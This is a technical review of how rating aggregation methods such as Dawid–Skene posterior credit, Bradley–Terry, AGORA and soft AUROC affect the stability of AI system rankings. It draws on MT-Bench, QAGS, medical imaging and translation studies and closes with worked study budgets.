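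In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had MT-Bench raters vote on the answers of two randomly chosen, anonymous systems, without marking either answer correct or incorrect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes the published data as about 3,300 such votes on 80 questions, cast mostly by graduate students with expertise in the topic.

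*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives the exact number of votes as 3,355, from the same 65 raters. The re-analysis has 6,710 labels, exactly twice that number, so each vote must have produced two labels, "correct" for the winner and "incorrect" for the loser, or "partly correct" for both in a tie. The second label adds no information because it follows from the first, but the model treats the two as separate observations.

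A more serious problem is that a response's label now depends on its opponent. Suppose that six systems answer a question, that every rater agrees on the order of the answers from best to worst, and that raters compare each pair once. Each response then receives five labels. A Dawid–Skene fit with two levels and one accuracy for all raters would settle on an accuracy of 78 per cent and give these credits:

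| True place | Wins and losses | Majority vote | Posterior expected credit | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 1 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4–1 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3–2 | 1 | 0.780 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 0 | 0.220 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1–4 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0–5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0 |

Although these raters never disagree, only two of the six responses have unanimous labels, and the average pairwise agreement is 67 per cent. The model's estimated error rate for these raters, who made no mistakes, is over 20 per cent. On MT-Bench, the ten highest estimated accuracies range from 74 to 82 per cent, about what the conversion alone would produce.

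So part of the disagreement that makes MT-Bench look like a hard test comes from the opponents. Zheng and colleagues found that two people voting on the same pair of responses agreed 63 per cent of the time on the first turn of a conversation and 67 per cent on the second, counting ties, or 81 and 82 per cent without ties. After the conversion, agreement is 53 per cent.

The example also shows why the conversion hides differences between good systems. Majority vote gives the top three responses full credit, and posterior expected credit leaves only 0.02 between the first and second. Vote share, which here is the win rate, keeps all six evenly spaced. The real scores are similar, with three systems within 0.07 of each other at the top and then a drop of 0.16 to Vicuna-13B. Vote share would have been the natural baseline for these data.

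A response can also win a comparison without being correct. If both systems get a mathematics question wrong, the less bad answer counts as "correct". The level of the scores has no clear meaning for the same reason. Every win for one response is a loss for another, so the 6,710 labels average exactly 0.5. The six majority-vote scores average 0.505, but the credit scores average 0.585, and the credit is higher for every system. The votes only compare the systems with one another, so they can't show that all the systems are better than their raw labels suggest.

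The conversion also affects the stability test. Leaving out a rater removes both that person's judgement and the opponents they happened to see. A response whose only comparison with GPT-4 is dropped will look better whoever the rater was. Some of the movement in rank therefore comes from the change of opponents, and there is no way to separate this from the effect of the rater's judgement in the published figures.

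The voting procedure is another problem for a model that treats raters as independent. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's verdict, the voting page displayed that verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. People called it reasonable in 75 per cent of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 per cent. If the published votes include the changed choices, then GPT-4, one of the six systems under test, influenced many raters in the same direction.

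#### The test of tie handling

Bonagiri and colleagues did check one part of the conversion, the treatment of ties. They recalculated the credit scores with ties worth 0.25, 0.5 (the original credit) or 0.75, with ties counted as wins or as losses, and with ties dropped. The scores change considerably. GPT-4, for example, scores 0.754 when ties count as losses and 0.930 when they count as wins. The models' order changes only once, when ties count as wins and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.939) moves ahead of GPT-4 (0.930).

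From this they conclude that their gains come from modelling disagreement and not from the conversion. The test cannot support that conclusion, because all six versions still turn a vote on a pair into labels for single responses, so they all have the problem of unequal opponents. The test also covers only the credit's scores and omits stability figures and results for majority vote or the hard label. It usefully shows that the order of these six systems does not depend much on ties, but it does not examine the stability gain.

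### Models that keep the pair together

An evaluator can avoid the conversion by modelling the votes as comparisons. Chatbot leaderboards have often used Elo ratings, a system from chess that raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after every match, so the ratings depend on the order of the votes. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead fit the ratings to all the votes at once by maximum likelihood, and prove that this gives consistent rankings. They also include each rater's ability in the formula for the probability of a win, so the fit estimates the raters' abilities and the systems' ratings together. In their experiments, this method was more stable than standard Elo.

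Aczel and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry model and assume that rater r gives a real judgement with probability $q_r$ and otherwise tosses a coin:

$$P(r\text{ prefers }i\text{ to }j)=q_r\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}+(1-q_r)\,\frac12$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the strength of system i. If one system has a strength of 4 and another 1, a rater with $q_r=1$ prefers the stronger system 80 per cent of the time, and a rater with $q_r=0.5$ does so 65 per cent of the time. Because the formula includes the opponent's strength, losing to a strong system lowers a system's estimated strength only a little, and the loser's output does not have to be treated as incorrect.

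The EM algorithm fits this model too. In each pass it calculates how likely each vote is to be a real judgement. For a rater with $q_r=0.8$ and a system with a 90 per cent chance of winning, a vote for the favourite gets a weight of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 0.88, and a vote for the underdog gets 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or 0.44. Raters who often back underdogs end up with a low $q_r$ and less influence.

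The model describes each rater with one number, which is much simpler than a confusion matrix. The lowest possible value, 0, describes a rater who votes by coin toss, so the model can ignore an adversarial rater but cannot learn from one by reversing the votes. The formula also has no outcome for a tie, although MT-Bench raters could declare one.

Aczel and colleagues tested stability by resampling the raters 10,000 times with replacement and comparing each new ranking with the full one. They ran their own model, an older one called Crowd-BT that also estimates rater quality, and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that treats all raters alike. These are the results for MT-Bench, with the last column calculated from Kendall's tau on the assumption that there are no ties:

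| Model | Kendall's tau | Same system in first place | Pairs out of order, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters alike | 0.957 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Aczel and colleagues' model | 0.968 | 100% | 0.24 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.974 | 100% | 0.19 |

Modelling the raters also helps here, but only slightly. It reduces the number of misordered pairs of systems from about one in every three resamples to one in every four or five.

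All three models, including the one that ignores rater quality, ranked the same system first in every resample. This consistency is hard to reconcile with the two best systems' credit scores of 0.847 and 0.840, unless the conversion to credit has hidden most of the difference between them. The two papers' stability figures are not comparable, because one reports tau after resampling with replacement and the other reports the spread of ranks over subsets. Bonagiri and colleagues did not include a Bradley–Terry model as a baseline, so they did not show that the credit is more stable than the usual way of handling such votes.

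Modelling raters matters more when some of them are bad. Aczel and colleagues also collected comparisons of compressed images from 50 people who had passed tests of eyesight and attention and 62 who had not. With the raters who had not passed, their model's top-ranked entry stayed first in 62 per cent of resamples, against 24 per cent for the model that treats all raters alike. Their model was also the only one of the three to rank the uncompressed reference image first, which is the closest thing to a known right answer in this kind of data. With the raters who had passed, both models' top-ranked entries stayed first about 99 per cent of the time. MT-Bench's graduate-student raters are more like this second group.

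### How much six systems can show

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the same 3,355 MT-Bench votes to test whether it matters who the raters are. Some of the votes came from the benchmark's own authors and the rest from recruited experts. Both groups had judged 292 of the comparisons, and each group was internally unanimous on 246 of these. The two groups gave different verdicts on 30.5 per cent of the 246 and named opposite winners on 8.5 per cent. Yet ranking the six systems by average credit per comparison gave the same order with either group's labels.

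Crowd workers and screened experts both judged MultiPref, a larger set of 10,461 comparisons between six other systems. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent of the comparisons where each group was unanimous, but again the ranking did not change.

Jha argues that this is weak evidence of robustness, because six systems that are far apart will stay in order under almost any treatment. On MultiPref, changing the group of raters moved a system's win rate by about two percentage points. Resampling the comparisons changed at least one system's place in 28 per cent of cases, so the unchanged ranking was partly luck. Jha then calculated what shifts of that size would do to longer leaderboards with systems spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

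| Systems on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours, percentage points | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve. Jha had only six systems to check it on, and for those it agrees closely with the resampling.

Perfect stability with two systems, or a small gain with six, gives little idea of how posterior expected credit would do on a leaderboard of 20 or 50 close competitors. None of these re-analyses tested it on a leaderboard like that, where a more stable rule would be most useful.

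### Averaged expert labels in medical imaging

The clearest evidence on real data for keeping the proportions comes from a different kind of evaluation, medical image classification. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on images that several people had labelled. They replaced the usual yes-or-no label with the average label, so an image in which six of ten experts see a disease counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

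One of their measures is a soft version of AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. With the images sorted from the highest score to the lowest and $p_i$ as the average label of image i, it is

$$\text{soft AUROC}=\frac{1}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i}p_j\,(1-p_i)$$

where $n^+$ is the sum of the $p_i$ and $n^-$ the sum of the $1-p_i$. Suppose that three images have average labels of 1, 0.6 and 0. A classifier that sorts them in that order scores 0.89. One that puts the disputed image above the unanimous one scores 0.71. With majority labels, both classifiers score a perfect 1, because the first two images are equally positive.

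Lionetti and colleagues applied this measure, and a similar version of average precision, to nine tasks. Three concerned the appearance of skin lesions and six findings on chest X-rays. The X-rays came from two collections, one with three labels per image and the other with eight. For each task they compared four standard neural networks, each with a simple classifier trained on its output.

The soft measures changed the winner on several tasks. For enlarged hearts in the collection with eight labels per image, the VGG-16 network went from third place by ordinary AUROC (0.717, against 0.752 for the leader) to first by the soft version (0.694 against 0.683). Lionetti and colleagues also re-ranked ten competition entries for the same finding. The first-place entry fell to sixth and the fourth-place entry rose to first, but the ten soft scores were close, all between 0.822 and 0.836.

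To test stability, they resampled each image's labels with replacement 1,000 times and compared the new rankings of the networks with the original ones. Soft average precision gave significantly more stable rankings than the ordinary version on eight of the nine tasks, but soft AUROC did so on only three. Their main text goes further, stating that soft measures were more consistent on all tasks, although on one of them, detecting a collapsed lung, the tests gave no support to either soft measure.

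These results favour averaging, but they do not test the Dawid–Skene model. On the nine tasks, the soft labels were vote shares or their equivalent on a graded scale. Lionetti and colleagues modelled the raters only for a further dataset about image faults, such as duplicates and wrong labels. They combined its labels with GLAD, which estimates each rater's ability and each item's difficulty. On that dataset, switching to soft average precision changed the ranking of some of the weaker methods, but the best method stayed the same for all three kinds of fault.

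The labels also describe inputs, not AI outputs. Every classifier is scored on the same X-rays and expert labels, so a mistaken label affects all their scores. When people rate outputs, each system has its own responses and labels, so a mistaken label affects only that system's score. The stability gains from medical images may therefore not carry over to chatbot rankings.

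## Measured costs: ratings, rater records and computing time

Posterior expected credit requires more from a rating study than majority vote or vote share. The evaluator has to record who gave each label, have raters label some of the same items, and collect enough labels from each rater to estimate that rater's confusion matrix. The computing takes little time compared with collecting these data.

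### How many numbers the model estimates

Each row of a confusion matrix adds up to 1, so a matrix for K levels contains K(K − 1) free numbers. That makes 2 per rater for yes-or-no labels, 6 for three levels and 20 for a five-point scale. The prior adds K − 1 more for the whole dataset. The datasets that Bonagiri and colleagues reanalysed differ widely in how many labels they offer for each number:

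| Dataset | Levels | Raters | Numbers in the matrices | Labels per rater | Labels per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3 | 65 | 390 | 103 | 17 |
| ConvAbuse | 3 | 8 | 48 | 1,196 | 199 |
| QAGS | 2 | 169 | 338 | 17 | 8.5 |
| MSLR | 3 | 2 | 12 | 39 | 6.5 |

The MT-Bench figures overstate how much evidence there is about each rater. Half of the labels follow automatically from the other half, so the average rater cast only about 52 votes. The labels are also spread unevenly across the rows of the matrix. Judging by how much the scores move when the middle level's credit changes, the average posterior probability of "partly correct" is about 0.18, so the average rater has about 19 labels for estimating that row. Even if the evaluator knew exactly which responses were partly correct, 19 independent labels would determine a probability near one half only to within about ±0.23.

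### Near-perfect raters on QAGS

On QAGS, two labels for the same sentence match only 77 per cent of the time, which would imply an accuracy of about 87 per cent if all raters were equally accurate on both levels. Bonagiri and colleagues nevertheless take the ten highest estimated rater accuracies, which run from 99.6 to 99.9 per cent, as a sign that disagreement is limited.

A rater who is right 87 per cent of the time has a 9 per cent chance of labelling 17 sentences without a mistake. Among 169 such raters, about 15 would have perfect records by luck. Ten near-perfect estimates are therefore no evidence that QAGS had even one near-perfect rater. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 17 correct labels out of 17 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84 per cent.

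The fit can also reinforce its own errors. QAGS has only three labels per sentence, so each rater's label helps determine the level the model checks it against. A label from a rater with an estimated accuracy of 99.8 per cent multiplies the odds in its favour by 499, while one from an 87 per cent rater multiplies them by 6.6. If the 99.8 per cent rater disagrees with two 87 per cent raters, the posterior probability that the first rater is right is still 0.92, and the next M-step counts that rater's label as another success.

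Pullin and colleagues warn that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which they consider implausible in most cases. Under the default prior in their R package, a rater with 17 correct labels, split about evenly between the two levels, would have an estimated accuracy of about 80 per cent. The choice of prior probably wouldn't change the ranking of the two QAGS systems, but it could change the gap between them, which is 0.259 under majority vote and 0.193 under posterior expected credit.

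### Why two raters are too few

Two raters are too few for three levels, as they are for two. Their labels can combine in nine ways, which gives eight independent frequencies, but there are 14 unknowns, six for each rater and two for the prior. With a third rater who labels every item, there are 26 frequencies for 20 unknowns.

A smaller example shows what goes wrong. Suppose A and B give yes-or-no labels and half of all responses are correct. Both say "correct" on 40 per cent of the responses, both say "incorrect" on another 40 per cent, and they split evenly on the rest. At least three sets of accuracies fit these frequencies perfectly:

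| Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Credit when A says "correct" and B "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 89% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 100% | 0 |

The disputed responses can get any credit from 0 to 1, depending on which solution the algorithm reaches. *STABLEVAL* starts from equal accuracies, so in this symmetrical case it would stay at the first solution. On real data, the smoothing, the starting values and the tie-breaking rule all affect which solution the algorithm reaches. The tie-breaking rule matters because the majority labels set the starting prior, and with two raters every disagreement is a tie.

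Posterior expected credit was the least stable of the three rules on MSLR. The fit gives the dataset's two raters accuracies of 79 and 65 per cent, but the evaluator cannot confirm from the 78 labels that the first rater is better.

### Rater records and overlap

Evaluators typically collect three to five labels per item and often lack identifiers that link each rater's labels across items, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Without these identifiers, an evaluator can fit only one confusion matrix for all raters. The posterior then depends only on how many raters chose each label, so a careless rater counts as much as a careful one.

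Raters also have to label some of the same items. On QAGS, the average pair of raters has 0.2 sentences in common, so at least about four in five pairs share none. The model can still connect these raters through chains of other raters, but each link is based on a few labels.

Riley and colleagues arranged the overlap between raters in two ways when they collected translation ratings. For English to German, they divided the documents into seven groups and rotated seven raters through them, so that raters A, B and C took the first group, B, C and D the second, and so on. Each rater worked on three groups, and 14 of the 21 possible pairs shared documents. For English to Chinese, one trio rated half of the documents and a different trio rated the other half. A model can compare the raters within each trio, but it can't distinguish a stricter trio from one that rated worse translations. The ranking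 of systems is still fairly safe, because each trio rated every system.

### Fewer numbers per rater

A simpler model of the rater can reduce the number of labels needed. Pullin and colleagues describe one that gives each rater one accuracy per level and treats all wrong labels as equally likely, so it needs K numbers per rater instead of K(K − 1). That assumption about wrong labels fits an ordered scale poorly. Among their anaesthetists, for example, most mistakes were only one grade away from the inferred true grade.

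Ahn's AGORA, a method for combining AI judges, also uses K numbers per judge but respects the order of the scale. If an item has quality θ, the probability that a judge gives it a rating of k or higher is

$$P(Y\ge k\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\theta-\beta_k)}}$$

Here α is the judge's reliability and the K − 1 thresholds $\beta_k$ describe how strict the judge is. When α is near 0, the ratings hardly depend on quality, and AGORA gives them almost no weight. The model requires α to be positive, so unlike a full confusion matrix, it cannot use ratings from a judge who reverses the scale.

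#### How many items it takes to beat a plain mean

Estimating reliabilities introduces errors of its own. Ahn measures accuracy by the squared correlation between the scores and the true qualities. With N items, imperfect estimates cost AGORA about κ/N of accuracy, where κ is a constant that depends on the judges. A plain mean of the ratings estimates nothing, but it loses a fixed amount Δ because it ignores the differences between judges. AGORA is therefore expected to win once N exceeds

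$$N_c=\frac{\kappa}{\Delta}$$

In one example, five judges' ratings correlate with true quality at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best possible combination has an accuracy of 0.793, compared with 0.744 for the plain mean. According to the theory, AGORA has an even chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90 per cent chance with 53. In 4,000 simulated datasets, it beat the mean 47 per cent of the time with 25 items and 96 per cent with 100. If the judges differed half as much, it would need about four times as many items, and if they were identical, it would never beat the mean.

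With more than two rating levels, the Dawid–Skene model needs more items than an order-based version of AGORA that also assumes discrete levels. With five judges, three levels and N items, its loss is about 8.4/N, against 2.35/N for the AGORA version, so it needs 3.6 times as many items for the same accuracy. With five levels, the losses are about 45.7/N and 3.81/N, a ratio of 12. Coming within 0.01 of the best possible accuracy would then take about 4,600 items with Dawid–Skene and about 380 with the AGORA version. With yes-or-no labels, the two models need the same number of items, because a two-level confusion matrix has only two free parameters.

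These ratios assume that the judges follow the order-based model. If quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene has a permanent loss of 0.002 to 0.004 with five judges in Ahn's calculations, but about 0.05 with forty.

#### A direct test against the mean

Ahn's benchmark results include a comparison between posterior expected credit and vote share, which the *STABLEVAL* simulations lack. The Dawid–Skene baseline scores each item by its posterior expected rating, which is posterior expected credit with the rating used as the credit. The plain mean weights each rating by the fraction of judges who gave it, so it extends vote share to a rating scale.

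The test used 100 random panels of five AI models, drawn from a pool of ten that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panels rated news summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings, first for samples of 50 items and then for the full set.

| Method | SummEval, 50 and 1,600 items | Topical-Chat, 50 and 360 | WMT22, 50 and 19,725 |
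|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518, 0.543 | 0.715, 0.703 | 0.441, 0.434 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536, 0.558 | 0.718, 0.705 | 0.439, 0.438 |
| Posterior expected rating | 0.514, 0.561 | 0.702, 0.717 | 0.420, 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545, 0.568 | 0.728, 0.729 | 0.450, 0.439 |

The posterior expected rating does worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks with 50 items, but better by 0.004 to 0.018 with the full sets. It beats the trimmed mean by 0.012 on Topical-Chat and by almost nothing on the other two, where the trimmed mean is the average of the three ratings left after dropping each item's highest and lowest. Dropping the judge who agrees least with the others and averaging the rest also beats the posterior expected rating with 50 items and roughly matches it with the full sets.

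Modelling judges is more worthwhile when some of them are bad. When Ahn added eight judges who rated at random to panels of five or seven, again with 50 items, the mean's correlation on Topical-Chat fell from 0.721 to 0.620, while the posterior expected rating's fell only from 0.709 to 0.686. On SummEval, however, the posterior expected rating's correlation also fell considerably, from 0.522 to 0.438. In theory the Dawid–Skene model gives a random judge no weight, but it has to estimate each judge's confusion matrix first, and 50 ratings are very few for estimating the 20 free parameters of a five-point matrix. AGORA's correlation fell by at most 0.007 on any of the three benchmarks.

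These results are limited evidence about *STABLEVAL* because they concern the order of individual items rather than the ranking of systems, and because Ahn fitted Dawid–Skene without smoothing, which probably worsened its performance most in the small samples.

### More items or more raters per item

An evaluator with a fixed budget can have many items rated once or fewer items rated several times. Riley and colleagues (2024) recommended one rating per item, but their data had at most three ratings per item, and they caution that the advice may not suit less expert raters or other tasks. Graham and colleagues (2015) had called for at least 15 ratings per item from crowd workers, but they wanted to score individual translations accurately.

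Riley and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to a rater model, which subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores and divides the result by the rater's standard deviation. This corrects for strictness with two numbers per rater and needs no overlap between raters, provided that they get comparable work. It made rankings more stable, especially in badly designed studies where a few people did most of the rating or different raters saw different systems' outputs.

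They also recommend equal workloads, although their evidence was mixed. Equal workloads made the English–German rankings more stable, but very unequal workloads made the English–Chinese rankings more stable. The English–Chinese raters often disagreed about which systems did best on a single document (an average tau of 0.29) but agreed well over all the documents they shared (0.85). A rater who sees most of the documents therefore gives a steadier ranking than several raters who each see a few.

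Later studies favoured more raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing*, studied seven datasets and found that adding raters often helped more than adding items when the ratings were numerical. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, came to a similar conclusion for five datasets with categorical ratings. They found that a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough as long as each item had more than ten raters.

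Both studies treated the ratings of different items as unrelated, even though the same people had rated many items. The 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues drops that assumption. It simulates two models from a set of human labels. One reproduces the raters' labels as well as a fresh sample of raters would, and the other does the same but with a fraction of its labels, here 30 per cent, changed at random. The study then finds the smallest number of ratings at which a significance test can detect that the first model is better.

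In one dataset, DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In another, raters labelled social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The table gives the number of ratings needed, with the most effective number of raters per item in brackets. "Tracked" means the simulation keeps each rater's labels together across items.

| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority label | Error against the raters' proportions |
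|---|---|---|
| DICES, raters tracked | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, not tracked | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, raters tracked | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, not tracked | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |

Using the raters' proportions to compare models takes fewer ratings than using majority labels, but many more raters per item. On DICES, the 1,000 ratings came from 100 raters on each of ten conversations, and 100 was the largest number of raters per item tried. When only 20 per cent of the second model's labels were changed, the proportions needed 2,500 ratings to give a significant result with raters tracked, while majority labels did not give one even with 50,000.

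Tracking which rater gave each label raised the cost on the toxicity data two- to fivefold. Ignoring that information overstates the amount of independent evidence.

The simulations conflict less with Riley and colleagues' findings than they seem to, because the simulations test something different. In them, raters label a shared set of inputs, and the evaluator checks how well each model reproduces those labels. The worse model is also worse by the same random fraction on every item, so a few items are enough to show which model is worse. When people rate the outputs of real systems, one system may be better on some prompts and worse on others, and ten prompts would be far too few. The evidence still favours spreading the ratings over many prompts when the goal is to rank systems.

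Posterior expected credit cannot estimate raters' accuracy unless they label some of the same items. An evaluator can limit this overlap by having all the raters label a small shared set and assigning each remaining item to just one of them.

### Computing time

Each EM pass goes through the labels twice, once per step, and each time does about one operation per level for each label. With L labels and K levels, a pass takes roughly 2KL operations, or about 40,000 for MT-Bench. A fit of 100 passes takes about 4 million operations, which a desktop computer running compiled code can do in well under a second.

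Bonagiri and colleagues ran everything on one machine with an Intel Core i9 processor. The full set of simulations took about five hours, or roughly 14 minutes for each of the 21 distinct configurations. Measuring ranking stability was the most demanding part, and the remaining experiments took negligible time.

Refitting the model for each of 1,000 bootstrap samples would take about 4 billion operations on MT-Bench. Even in plain Python, at perhaps 10 million operations a second, this would take about seven minutes, so computing time is no reason to leave uncertainty about the raters out of the intervals.

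Full Bayesian sampling takes more computing time. Pullin and colleagues use four chains in their example fit, and a typical chain has 2,000 steps. If each step evaluates the likelihood ten times, the total is 80,000 passes through the data instead of 100. One such fit would still take minutes on a dataset the size of MT-Bench, but repeating it for 100 subsets of raters could take hours.

Pullin and colleagues describe a shortcut for studies in which every rater labels every item. Items with the same pattern of labels contribute equally to the log-likelihood, so the program can compute that contribution once and multiply it by the number of items with the pattern. Five dentists giving yes-or-no labels can produce only 32 patterns, however many teeth they examine. The shortcut saves little computing time on MT-Bench, because different responses have different raters.

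Planning a study can take longer than analysing it. The simulations by Pandita and colleagues took 12 to 18 hours per dataset on a 16-core machine.

### A worked budget for six systems

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare six systems and can afford 6,000 yes-or-no ratings from ten raters. At one minute per rating, that is 100 hours of work. The evaluator considers three designs, each of which gives all six responses to a prompt to the same rater or raters:

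- 1,000 prompts with one rater each, scored by vote share
- 800 prompts with one rater each and 20 prompts that all ten raters label, scored by posterior expected credit
- 333 prompts with three raters each, scored by posterior expected credit

In the second design, the shared prompts use a fifth of the budget. Each rater labels 120 shared responses, about 60 at each level if half are correct. An accuracy of 80 per cent can then be estimated to within about ten percentage points at each level, which is rough but good enough to identify a rater who is guessing. With three levels, there would be only 20 shared labels for each number in a rater's matrix.

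For two systems that are right about half the time, the smallest difference in success rates that amounts to two standard errors is

$$\text{gap}=2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\sum_k n_k J_k}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of a system's responses that k raters labelled, and $J_k$ is the squared slope divided by the variance of a single credit. For raters who are 80 per cent accurate, $J_k$ is 1.44 with one rater, 2.65 with three and 3.80 with ten. The second design gives 800 × 1.44 + 20 × 3.80 = 1,228, which corresponds to a gap of 8.1 percentage points. The table shows the gaps for three kinds of panel. These figures assume the accuracies are known and the three-person panels mix the two kinds of rater as evenly as possible.

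| Accuracy of the ten raters | Vote share, one rater per prompt | Credit, 20 shared prompts | Credit, three raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Five at 70%, five at 90% | 7.5 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Five at 50%, five at 90% | 11.2 | 8.5 | 9.2 |

Vote share performs better when the raters are equally good or differ moderately, because using labels to estimate the raters' accuracy loses more than the better weighting gains. Posterior expected credit performs clearly better when half the raters are guessing. Having three raters for every prompt is never the best choice here.

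The gaps are between true success rates, so the evaluator has to correct the published scores for their slope. Without this correction, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time would score only about 0.65 in the second design if most outputs have a single rating, the prior is pooled and all the raters are 80 per cent accurate.

The evaluator could do better still by collecting the shared ratings first. If the five raters who prove to be 90 per cent accurate then label the other 800 prompts, the gap falls to 6.1 points for either mixed panel. Those five raters are equally good, so a plain average of their labels would rank the systems about as well as posterior expected credit. On questions of taste, the evaluator should find out whether the other five were careless or applying a different standard before excluding them.
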